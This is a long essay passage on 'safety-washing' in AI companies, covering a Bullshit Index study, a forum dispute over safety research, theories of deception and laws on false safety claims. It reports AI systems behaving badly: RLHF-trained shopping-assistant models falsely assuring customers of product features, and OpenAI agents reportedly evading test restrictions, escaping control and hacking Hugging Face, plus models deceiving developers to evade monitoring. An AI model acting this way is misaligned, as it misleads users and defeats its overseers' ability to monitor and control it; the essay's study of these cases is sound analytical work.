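For the honest speaker, μ₁ is 0.825, μ₀ is 0.175, σ is 0.335 and q is 0.5, so r is 0.65 / 0.335 × 0.5, or 0.97. The liar has the same index because his claims depend on his beliefs just as closely, but in reverse. Anyone who knew he always lied could learn the truth from him, but nobody could learn anything from the indifferent speaker. This is one way to understand Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is the greater enemy of truth.

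Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. In their main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant with a list of each product's features. The customer could see only the prices and asked about one feature. For the cheapest product, the list showed the feature as present, showed it as absent or didn't mention it. They tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models from 2023 and 2024, before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction.

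Before the training, Llama-3-8b told customers that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where it was absent and 20.9 percent of cases where the list didn't mention it. Afterwards, the rates were 67.9 and 84.5 percent. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models' measured beliefs changed much less than their claims, so Liang and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly weakened the link between belief and claim and had not made the models worse at estimating the truth. The model gave false assurance most often when it had no information, which is Lab B's situation.

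Liang and colleagues also used another AI model to identify particular forms of bullshit. In the shopping experiment, misleading but true statements became 57.8 percent more frequent after the training, and unverified claims 55.6 percent more frequent. Customers also gave more top ratings. But when people were asked to label bullshit, they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. The AI judge agreed reasonably well with the majority, and perfectly when at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer. The low agreement among people is a reason to prefer the index, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as bullshit.

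The index can't reliably measure indifference when a model's claims never vary, because it depends on the correlation between beliefs and claims. On another set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would normally suggest almost total indifference. However, that analysis included only cases where the product had a known flaw, and a perfectly honest model would admit the flaw every time. The correlations printed next to these scores also appear to be ten times too large for the formula, so it is best not to rely on them.

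### Could the index measure a company?

An auditor with access to a company's files could try the same calculation. For each safety statement the company considered making, p would be the probability that the statement was true given the company's internal evidence, and y would be 1 if the company published it. Companies rarely announce that their products are unsafe, so silence would have to count as 0. The index would be near 0 if the company published only what its tests supported, and near 1 if it published whatever the sales department wanted, regardless of the evidence.

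Lab B has no test results, so the auditor has no p to enter. The index can detect people who ignore the evidence they have, but not people who never collect any. The auditor could treat the absence of evidence as a p of 0.5, but that would only be a convention. The index also needs many claims, and each of the four labs has made only one. A company that accurately publishes all its good results and hides all its bad ones can seriously mislead the public and still score close to 0, because each claim it publishes is true.

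The formula cannot be calculated for a company that always makes the same claim, because q is 1 and there is no μ₀. The auditor can instead take the share of improvements that the company announced as improvements and subtract the share of declines that it announced as improvements. Suppose that a company releases eight models after its first and calls each one safer than the last, although its own tests show improvement in five cases and decline in three. It would score 100 − 100 = 0 percentage points, compared with 100 − 0 = 100 for a company that kept to its evidence.

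Neither measure can distinguish an indifferent company from an ordinary liar. The liar in the table always says the opposite of what he believes, but people who lie for profit always say the flattering thing, which is sometimes true. If the executives in the example had read the test results and hidden the three declines, their score would also be 0. The auditor could say with confidence that readers could learn nothing about the company's test results from its announcements. She would have to establish who had read the results to find out whether the executives had lied.

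## Incentives that skew research without conscious deceit

A company's safety claims can become inaccurate even when everyone involved is honest and cares about the truth. A shopkeeper whose scale reads light loses money, notices and has it repaired, but if it reads heavy, he has no reason to check. He never means to cheat anyone, yet the errors that last are the ones that make him money. The incentive-based definition of "safety-washing" includes research that goes wrong in this way. The clearest statement of this definition is a 2025 argument on LessWrong.

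### The dispute over the fellows' papers

In August 2025 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, encouraged readers to apply to the Anthropic Fellows programme, which offers mentorship in safety research. A critic replied that two papers from the previous round were not about safety. One found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It had a section on alignment but was mostly about other things. The other introduced a way to train models without labelled answers, and its abstract promoted the method as an improvement to the training of leading models.

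The critic rejected two arguments for counting the second paper as safety research. The first was that the fellows had shown their method made a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. But they measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which mostly tracks general ability, and helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca, a set of mostly innocuous instructions, such as a request to design a sudoku. The second was that the method might help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The critic answered that the method rewards answers for being consistent with one another, and bad values can be as consistent as good ones.

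A defender of the programme didn't contest these points directly. Because research often drifts from its original aim, the defender thought it healthy for about one project in six to fall outside safety and another one in six to serve both safety and capability. The defender also argued that the paper on longer reasoning had grown out of a safety initiative that had run for years, and that holding it back would have left the fellows with nothing to show and kept its safety findings from readers. The critic replied that presenting capabilities research under a safety brand was surely safetywashing, but later added that the researchers had not done so intentionally and that "accidental safetywashing" might be a better term.

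The defender rejected the term. On one definition the defender offered, companies want good publicity and therefore advertise their safety, which leads to no research, fake research, or research with a safety theme by people who mostly don't care about threats to humanity's survival. The programme did not fit, since by the defender's count at least four of its six projects were aimed at safety and the mentors cared about it. The defender also held that this definition requires intent, so that "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than "accidental first-degree murder". (The defender's other definition was the benchmark test of Ren and colleagues.)

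The comparison with murder doesn't fit the definition it was meant to support. First-degree murder requires an intention to kill, but the publicity definition requires only that a company wants to look good and is unconcerned about the risk. A company can meet that definition without wanting to deceive anyone. Homicide would be a closer comparison, because it can be accidental.

Another commenter, who was sceptical of research done inside AI companies, objected that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming. A commenter who knew several of the papers' authors then asked why the critic didn't just call the papers "bad safety research". This commenter thought the critic and the authors disagreed about how research leads to safer AI, but that "safety washing" was a personal attack on the authors' motives. The same commenter was confident that the authors were sincere and guessed that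 both papers did more good than harm.

The sceptic gave the fullest version of the incentive-based definition when the acquaintance asked what "safety-washing" meant. On this definition, someone at a company building advanced AI safety-washes if the company's economic and reputational incentives substantially skew that person's safety research. The reasoning may contain errors that tend to favour the company, or the work as a whole may be better explained by a process that serves the company's incentives than by a neutral concern about risk. This process can be subconscious and spread over many people. The sceptic admitted that this is hard to judge, because people are good at deceiving themselves.

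The term "bad safety research" leaves out the pattern that interested the sceptic, in which a company's errors lean the same way. If the errors are random, readers can correct for them by reading more studies. If the studies are all skewed the same way, reading more of them only makes readers more confident in the mistake. Similarly, averaging the readings from ten unsteady scales gives roughly the right weight, but not if all ten read heavy.

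### The tobacco scientist

The sceptic objected to treating suspicion itself as an attack. They had not read the papers and made no claim about their authors. Billions of dollars depend on building more capable AI, and the sceptic argued that people would distrust safety researchers in any other industry, such as those studying "cigarette safety" at a large tobacco company.

The acquaintance answered that the careers differ, because tobacco companies did not generally recruit from a community of people who had spent years worrying about cigarettes. If they had, and the recruits had then published papers in favour of smoking, some might have been corrupted, but the acquaintance thought many would probably just have been wrong, perhaps because they saw distorted data or worked among people who all believed the same thing. Deliberate washing should also produce defectors, and the acquaintance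 knew of nobody who had left Anthropic and accused it of this, even privately.

The sceptic disputed each part of the reply. Many fellows had not spent years in the safety community. Tobacco companies' statisticians had presumably also started out meaning to be honest, after years of training by teachers who prized honesty, and it had not protected them much. On defectors, the sceptic claimed to have talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe it in these terms, but who kept quiet in public partly because the company had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic has said it does not plan to enforce these agreements. This second-hand testimony from unnamed people can't be given much weight, but the sceptic's point that silence proves little is sound. The sceptic noted that many people who dealt with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX knew it was reckless,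 and few of them spoke up before it collapsed.

The two were also partly arguing about different accusations. The acquaintance was defending the researchers against a charge of *intentional* washing. Defectors are relevant to that charge because staff who take part in a fraud know about it, but researchers who have talked themselves into something have nothing to confess. The sceptic complained that nobody in the thread had alleged a conscious plot, and expected that even the private notes of most tobacco statisticians would show that they thought their work was honest.

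The comparison with the tobacco industry is weakest on how to tell whether research is skewed. By the 1950s, scientists outside the industry had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so a historian can check a company study against it and see which way the study erred. Much of AI safety research can't be checked this way. Someone who thinks a paper is useless for safety is usually relying on a forecast of how AI will develop, and the paper's authors have a different forecast.

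### Whether motives need more evidence than mistakes

The acquaintance denied asking for extra evidence out of politeness and claimed to favour saying things that are rude and correct. They said "this person is wrong because of warped motives" needs more support than "this person is wrong" because it is a more complicated hypothesis. The sceptic replied that people use the words "personal attack" and "rude" to invoke a rule against saying something, so anyone who uses them raises the standard of evidence, whether or not they mean to.

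The acquaintance is partly right. Every paper that is wrong because of incentives is also wrong, so the narrower claim can never be more probable than the broader one. But that comparison matters only while people are still deciding whether the paper is wrong. Once they agree that it is, incentives are one possible explanation, along with inexperience, bad luck and a mistaken theory. Each adds a cause to the claim of error, and none is simpler than the others. How likely each one is depends on how often it produces errors of that kind.

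A better reason for caution is that a false accusation hurts the person accused, and critics who repeatedly accuse sincere people will lose their attention. This is a reason to be careful about publishing a charge, but critics can still consider it. The two commenters disagreed less on this than they seemed to. The acquaintance accepted that intentional washing was possible, and would have objected much less to a critic who said a researcher was probably mistaken and biased, with a ten percent chance of deliberate washing.

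Other readers thought that a disagreement about blame lay behind the dispute over evidence. One argued that researchers would resist the phrase "accidental safetywashing" as long as it implied that they had done something wrong, and that it should imply this. On this view, someone who provides cover for a tobacco company is responsible for doing so, even if he has persuaded himself that the work is fine. Another preferred to show people the damage they had done. If a passenger on a crowded subway has crushed a stranger's food without noticing, it is more useful to tell him what he crushed than to announce that you are holding him accountable. This commenter acknowledged that someone who is paid not to notice such damage may be hard to reach.

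### Deception without a deceiver

Biologists have long described animals as deceiving one another without assuming that the animals intend anything. In some *Photuris* firefly species, females imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, and eat the males that come. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a precise definition of deception that does not refer to what the sender wants or believes. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state of affairs or raises it for a false one. It is deceptive if this happens systematically and benefits the sender while harming the receiver.

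The same calculation works for companies. Suppose 100 companies each sell a filter, 40 of the filters work well and 60 work poorly, and each company announces success if its filter passes an in-house test. Good filters always pass. Only 10 percent of poor filters pass if companies recheck every result, but 50 percent pass if companies recheck only disappointing results, as the shopkeeper did with his scale. The table shows the outcome if all 100 companies follow the same practice.

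| How the companies check | Good filters announced | Poor filters announced | Share of announcements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| They recheck every result | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| They recheck only bad results | 40 | 30 | 57% |

Before any announcement, a school should think a filter is 40 percent likely to work well. If it hears an announcement and assumes that the company is careful, it will raise this to 87 percent. If the filter is actually poor, the school's probability that it is poor has fallen from 60 percent to 13 percent, and the company has made a sale. This meets Skyrms's conditions for deception, although the company's staff believed the result and would have been upset to learn that it was wrong.

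The school would be misled even if it knew how the companies checked their results. It would then raise its estimate that a filter is good to only 57 percent, but buying would still be the better choice if a good filter helps the school as much as a poor one harms it. On average, the school would benefit from following the announcements, making 40 good purchases for every 30 bad ones. Skewed testing can therefore last a long time. Schools would do better to ignore the announcements only if more than two thirds of poor filters passed.

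The example also bears on the dispute about evidence. Careful companies would have announced 6 poor filters anyway, so lopsided checking caused about 24 of the 30 false announcements. Someone who finds that one of these announcements is false can therefore be about 80 percent confident that lopsided checking caused it. She doesn't need to know anything about the people who wrote it, but she does need to know how often careful companies make the same mistake.

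However, Skyrms's conditions can count too many statements as deceptive. Suppose a filter might block 60, 80 or 99 of every 100 requests, all equally likely, and a lab that knows the figure is 80 truthfully announces "at least 80". The announcement raises the probability of the true figure from a third to a half, but it carries misinformation because it raises the probability of 99 by the same amount. If the lab gains from such statements and its customers lose, the lab counts as deceptive. That result is reasonable when a company words its announcements to hint at 99, but harsh when it has only rounded down to be safe.

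In *Deception: a functional account* (2018), Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte criticise the standard accounts and argue that a deceptive state is one whose *function* is to cause misinformation. They add that the deceiver need not gain directly and the target need not lose. In biology, a trait's function is usually the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The 6 false announcements by careful companies are like the noise, because they don't explain why those companies test the way they do. At the other companies, the habit of rechecking only bad results may survive because it lets poor filters through and so brings in sales. If so, misleading people is part of the habit's function.

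A theory of function has to identify what does the selecting. In fireflies it is the survival of offspring, and in a company it could be funding, promotion or a decision about which result to announce. Suppose ten teams honestly test a filter that blocks 60% of attacks, and each team's figure is off by about ten points in a random direction. If the company publishes the highest figure, perhaps because it assumes the best score came from the best team, the published number will on average be about 75%, or 15 points too high, even though no team was biased. Publicity adds to this pressure because, as a commenter on Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* observed, marketing yourself as doing something good always costs less than doing it.

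Selection can also affect who does the research. A reader of the 2025 thread who was thinking of applying to the fellows programme suspected that the people willing to do short-term safety research had not thought far enough ahead to see how it might backfire. If so, companies could fill their safety teams with sincere optimists without changing anyone's mind.

Skyrms's account classifies the four labs nearly as the effect-based definition does, provided that the labs profit and the practice is systematic. Labs A and B qualify, as does Lab C if its flawed test is part of a pattern. Lab D does not, because its readers ended up closer to the truth. Artiga and Paternotte's account could include Lab D, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does.

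### What would they have done for nothing?

Applying the incentive-based definition to real research requires guessing what the same people would have done without the incentive. Scholl did this for the hotels and their towels. For AI research, the obvious comparison is with similar researchers who receive no money from AI companies. If university groups choose the same topics and report equally favorable results, the company's money probably isn't the explanation. But companies hire people who already find their approach convincing, so any difference between the groups may have existed before the company paid them.

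The comparison group may also be shrinking. In another discussion under Hubinger's posts, a commenter worried that Anthropic had hired so many of the most capable safety researchers that it was shaping the whole field, and that many of the rest held similar views. The commenter was concerned that an organisation subtly influences what its members notice, even when they try to stay independent, but didn't accuse anyone of behaving badly by joining.

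The direction of a company's corrected mistakes can be evidence of skew, whether or not anyone intended it. If honest mistakes are as likely to hurt the company as to flatter it, the chance that at least nine out of ten will flatter it is about 1 percent. A critic using this test would have to decide in advance what counts as flattering and allow for the fact that outsiders look hardest for flattering errors.

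Almost all professional researchers have some incentive, so a definition that required only an incentive would be useless. University scientists need publications, and charities need donors, who may give more when the news is alarming. One of Hubinger's commenters recalled having to cut an academic science paper's admission that the researchers had chosen a chemical because it was easier to get than an expensive alternative. Nobody wrote anything false, but readers lost a fact that would have made the choice look less scientific. The sceptic's definition partly avoids this problem by requiring a substantial skew and a better explanation than concern about risk. It leaves unclear how much skew is substantial, and in many cases concern about risk and the alternative explanation will fit equally well.

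### Sincere and convenient

The debate over how governments should treat Chinese AI models shows how closely sincere concern about safety can align with commercial interest. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, describes American companies warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. These models are also cheaper, and a Mozilla report estimated that open-weight models had come within about four months of the best closed American ones. Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and that the companies are commercially vulnerable because they have many users but little to stop them from leaving.

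Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of American calls to slow down AI development "very suspicious", though she too believes that the companies have real safety concerns. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because as open-weight models catch up, they become both more dangerous if misused and more of a commercial threat. A company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about sales would both start to worry at about the same time.

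Only cases where safety and profit conflict can provide evidence that separates the explanations. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model behaved better than its predecessor on an internal test, with misaligned outcomes down from 18.8 to 3.4 percent, but also that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A company concerned only with sales would have had little reason to volunteer the second finding. Loke complains that influential people in American AI portray open models as inherently less secure, although OpenAI's own models got around test restrictions in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial bias would predict more concern about competitors' products than about one's own, but that doesn't make the warnings false. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, is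 also troubled by open models whose refusals people have removed.

Von Thun wants to keep the companies from forming a "safety cartel" that sets the rules for everybody. He would object to one even if the companies were sincere, so his proposal does not depend on which motive is stronger. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that the shares would have changed the verdict.

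### Useful work that also pays

A company may develop a better filter only because customers will pay for it. Even if the filter works and the company describes it accurately, the second half of the sceptic's definition would make it safety-washing, because profit explains the work better than concern about risk does. The same definition would condemn a firm that made reliable smoke alarms for profit, which seems strange when the alarms protect people from fires.

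The first half of the definition avoids this result because it requires errors that favour the company. A defender of the incentive-based definition could keep just that half, so that work would be safety-washing only if it signalled more risk reduction than the evidence supported and incentives explained the excess. The accurate filter would then not count as safety-washing.

This version requires everything the evidence-based definition does, plus a cause, so it is harder to prove. Knowing the cause helps predict whether the lab's later figures will be sound. If Lab C was unlucky, it can repair its test and its next figure will probably be sound. If it stopped checking because it liked the number, repairing the test will fix this figure but not the habit, and the lab will need someone who does not profit from the result to check the next one.

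## How the law judges false claims with and without intent

For well over a century, judges and regulators have had to decide when to require proof of a guilty mind before acting against a false claim. Their answer depends on what they are being asked to do. An investor who sues for fraud must usually show that the speaker did not honestly believe the claim. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to drop a false advertisement even if everyone at the company believes it.

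### Deceptive advertising by honest companies

The FTC's test for deceptive advertising, published in 1983, requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how reasonable members of that group would understand it. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The test does not depend on what the company knew or wanted. The FTC also does not have to prove that anyone suffered actual injury, according to an outline of advertising law by Fair (2019).

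Fair cites Kraft v. FTC (1992), in which a US appeals court approved the test. Kraft had truthfully advertised that it used five ounces of milk in each slice of its processed cheese. But processing removed about 30 percent of the milk's calcium, and the FTC found that viewers would expect a slice to contain as much calcium as five ounces of milk. As with the claim gap, the question was how the audience would understand the words.

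The FTC would call the announcements of Labs A, B and C deceptive, because all three would lead a reasonable customer to expect a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests. But "deceptive" sounds like "dishonest", so people can misunderstand the FTC's term in the same way as "safety-washing".

The FTC generally does not pursue exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, which lawyers call puffery. It would probably not pursue a company for saying that safety is at the heart of everything it does, though critics of safety-washing often complain about this kind of statement.

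### Evidence before the claim

Under the FTC's substantiation policy, a firm also breaks the law if it advertises an objective claim without already having a reasonable basis for it. If the advertisement mentions support, as in "tests prove", the FTC expects the firm to have at least that support. Otherwise, it assumes that consumers expect a reasonable basis. How much evidence is reasonable depends on, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. A small firm that makes modest claims about a harmless product therefore needs less evidence than a lab that advertises protection against weapon-making.

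Claims about safety features face a stricter standard. According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser may not make one "without possessing and relying upon" competent and reliable scientific evidence. Suppose a copywriter invents a figure that her company's engineers happen to have confirmed. Her claim is not safety-washing under the evidence-based definition, but the company has still broken the FTC's rule because it did not rely on the evidence it possessed.

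Lab D also breaks the rule, even though its figure is true, because it had no evidence on the day of the announcement. A later test can't undo the violation, but the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case. Officials with limited time would have little reason to sue a company whose filter works as advertised.

The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices are similar. Under a 2005 directive, courts can order a trader to stop a misleading practice without proof of intent or negligence. They can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader supplies none. Lab D might do better under this rule than in the United States, because it could have its filter tested before the hearing.

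In March 2024, Denmark's Western High Court found the meat producer Danish Crown's slogan "climate-controlled pig" misleading, but allowed another to the effect that Danish pork was more climate-friendly than people think. The judges ruled on the two slogans separately and did not have to decide whether Danish Crown was a greenwasher.

Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, adds stricter EU rules for environmental claims. Traders may no longer describe a product in general terms such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. A promise about the future, such as carbon neutrality by 2040, needs a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. The directive doesn't cover AI safety, but a similar rule for AI would apply to the vague statements that the FTC tends to ignore, and it would give outsiders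 a plan to check promises against.

### Fraud, honest belief and recklessness

The leading English case on fraud, Derry v Peek (1889), concerned a tramway company in Plymouth. Its directors issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to run its trams by steam instead of horses. But the company first needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, and the directors assumed that getting it was a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares relying on the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit.

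He lost in the House of Lords because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. He regarded recklessness as one way of lacking belief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. An unreasonable belief could be evidence of dishonesty, but it was not fraud in itself.

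Recklessness in this sense is close to what Frankfurt called bullshit. Lab B's copywriter would have committed fraud if she knew that her figure had no source and a customer lost money by relying on it. The managers who approved the figure because they assumed somebody had checked it are like the tramway directors, who were careless but believed what they published. Lab C's staff would not be liable for fraud if they really missed the flaw in their test, even if it was obvious.

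Parliament thought this too lenient to directors who raise money from the public. The Directors Liability Act 1890 made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. The Act gave investors a claim that did not require them to prove dishonesty, but it did not change the meaning of fraud.

American securities law has a similar division. In Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976), customers of a Chicago brokerage had put money into accounts that its president invented. They sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a competent audit would have exposed him. The US Supreme Court held that investors who sue for damages under the main rule against securities fraud must prove *scienter*, a state of mind that includes intent to deceive. It ruled that negligence was not enough but left open whether recklessness could be.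 Most lower courts have since accepted some form of recklessness, often only where the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have known of it.

In Aaron v. SEC (1980), the Supreme Court read a single section of the Securities Act of 1933 as containing both an intent-based rule and an effect-based rule, based on the wording of its clauses. The Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove scienter under the clause that bans schemes "to defraud". It required no scienter under two other clauses. One bans obtaining money through untrue statements of important facts. The other bans conduct that would operate as a fraud on buyers, and the Court observed that this clause concerns the effect of the conduct on investors, not how culpable anyone was.

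The SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive in its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, which it settled in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their data to choose investments, which it did not do. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC charged both firms under provisions of the Investment Advisers Act that require only negligence. Delphia paid a civil penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC had some evidence that Delphia was more than negligent. According to its order, Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data, then continued to make similar claims.

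### SB 53 and the four labs

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Large developers also may not make misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties.

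The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. A developer therefore breaks the law if it publishes a misleading statement in bad faith, or in good faith but carelessly. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* described the provision as a penalty for "bad-faith materially false statements", which is too narrow because it omits honest statements made without reasonable grounds.

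Suppose the four invented labs are frontier developers and their filter is meant to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction, so the announcement concerns catastrophic risk. The table compares SB 53 with two older rules.

| Lab | FTC rule on evidence | Fraud under Derry v Peek | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken, since its own test gave 60 | Yes | Broken |
| B | Broken | Yes, if the person responsible had no belief in the figure | Broken, since nobody had reasonable grounds |
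| C | Depends on the quality of the test | No | Exempt if the flaw was hard to see, broken if it was obvious |
| D | Broken | No, because the figure is true | Unclear |

Lab D's case is unclear because its figure is true, so the state would have to show that the announcement misled people about something other than the figure. The state could argue that an exact percentage implies a test, and that Lab D therefore misled the public about how it manages risk. If a court agreed, the exception would not protect Lab D, because it acted in bad faith. Otherwise, SB 53 leads to nearly the same results as the definition that judges a claim by the evidence behind it.

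An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exception among several amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same analysis names Anthropic as a supporter. Without the exception, Lab C would be liable for an error that no competent tester could have found, which would give labs a reason to publish nothing.

In the forum discussion of SB 53, some commenters feared that penalizing false statements would still lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. One answered that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as developers had to publish sufficiently detailed statements. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so they cannot escape the ban by saying nothing, but they can write the frameworks vaguely.

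The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, banned only *knowingly* false or materially misleading statements in the safety documents it required. Under that wording, Lab A would be liable, Lab B probably would not be, and Lab C would not be, however obvious the flaw in its test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

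### A dispute over an ambiguous promise

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made an early accusation under SB 53 over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its safety framework required special safeguards for such models, for instance to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

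OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

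If OpenAI stated that it had complied and was wrong, the ambiguity would support a defence of good faith. It is harder to judge whether its reading was reasonable, because a company that writes its own rules can make them unclear and then choose the convenient interpretation. The exception also applies only to statements. A developer that fails to follow its framework breaks a separate duty, and an honest misreading does not excuse that failure in the same way.

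The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's big case against OpenAI, nine months later, was about something else.

### The cases of 2026

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law bans "fraudulent" business practices, which California courts have interpreted as practices likely to deceive the public. The state need not prove intent.

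The state alleges a familiar gap between OpenAI's claims and its conduct. It says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is worse than missing one, but the state doesn't need to prove which happened to show that the assurances were misleading. Its lawyers use the word "knowingly" about the development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, not about the assurances. To win on the assurances, the state need only show that they were likely to deceive.

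In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Those reports are a better defense against a charge of concealment than against the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were wrong. California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

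Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer protection laws. They allege, among other things, that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, as Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told the press that the company was "lying to Iowans", but her lawyers may not have to prove that it lied. Under Iowa's consumer fraud statute, the state can generally win an injunction or reimbursement without showing that a company meant to deceive or knew its claim was false.

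Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June under several legal standards, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses them of deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. It also relies on strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took every care. If the state cannot prove what Altman knew, it can still win on the other counts.

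The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. About two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which cites Axios. With both sets of documents, investigators can compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew at the time. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. None of these cases has yet established that an AI company misled anybody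 about safety.

### Whether heavier penalties need more fault

These rules suggest that an order to stop or correct a claim requires only proof that the claim misleads, while heavier penalties require knowledge or recklessness. The FTC's powers fit this pattern fairly well. The agency can order an advertiser to stop without proving any state of mind, but to fine a company more than $50,000 per violation under its notice of penalty offences, it must prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. A company may know that, though, and still sincerely believe its own figure. Similarly, the SEC can impose the higher tiers of securities penalties only if it shows fraud, deceit, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule.

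A company can also be penalised for false claims without intending to deceive anyone. Delphia and Global Predictions paid six-figure penalties on charges that required only negligence. In Florida a company risks $10,000 per violation if it *should have known* that its conduct was deceptive. California's penalty of $2,500 per violation requires no proof of any state of mind, although judges must consider wilfulness when they set the amount. Under SB 53, a developer that was honest but careless can face the maximum penalty of $1 million.

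People can be fined for false claims even if they did not intend to deceive. What they knew usually affects how much they pay, and sometimes whether they pay at all. Judges reserve findings of fraud, and the damages and criminal charges that can follow, for people with a guilty mind. Peek could not prove that the tramway directors had committed fraud, but after 1890 an investor in his position could get his money back without proving it.

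### Where the comparison fails

Most critics lack the subpoena power that California used on OpenAI in September 2026. According to the California Department of Justice, the company then admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No outsider could have got that number by asking. But the state complains that OpenAI mostly sent it public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even a subpoena may not reveal who knew what.

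SB 53 gives officials other sources of evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The California Legislature also provided for employees to report dangers and violations, which could reveal that somebody at a company like Lab A knew the real figure. But the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments also stay confidential, so the public benefits from this evidence mainly when officials act on it.

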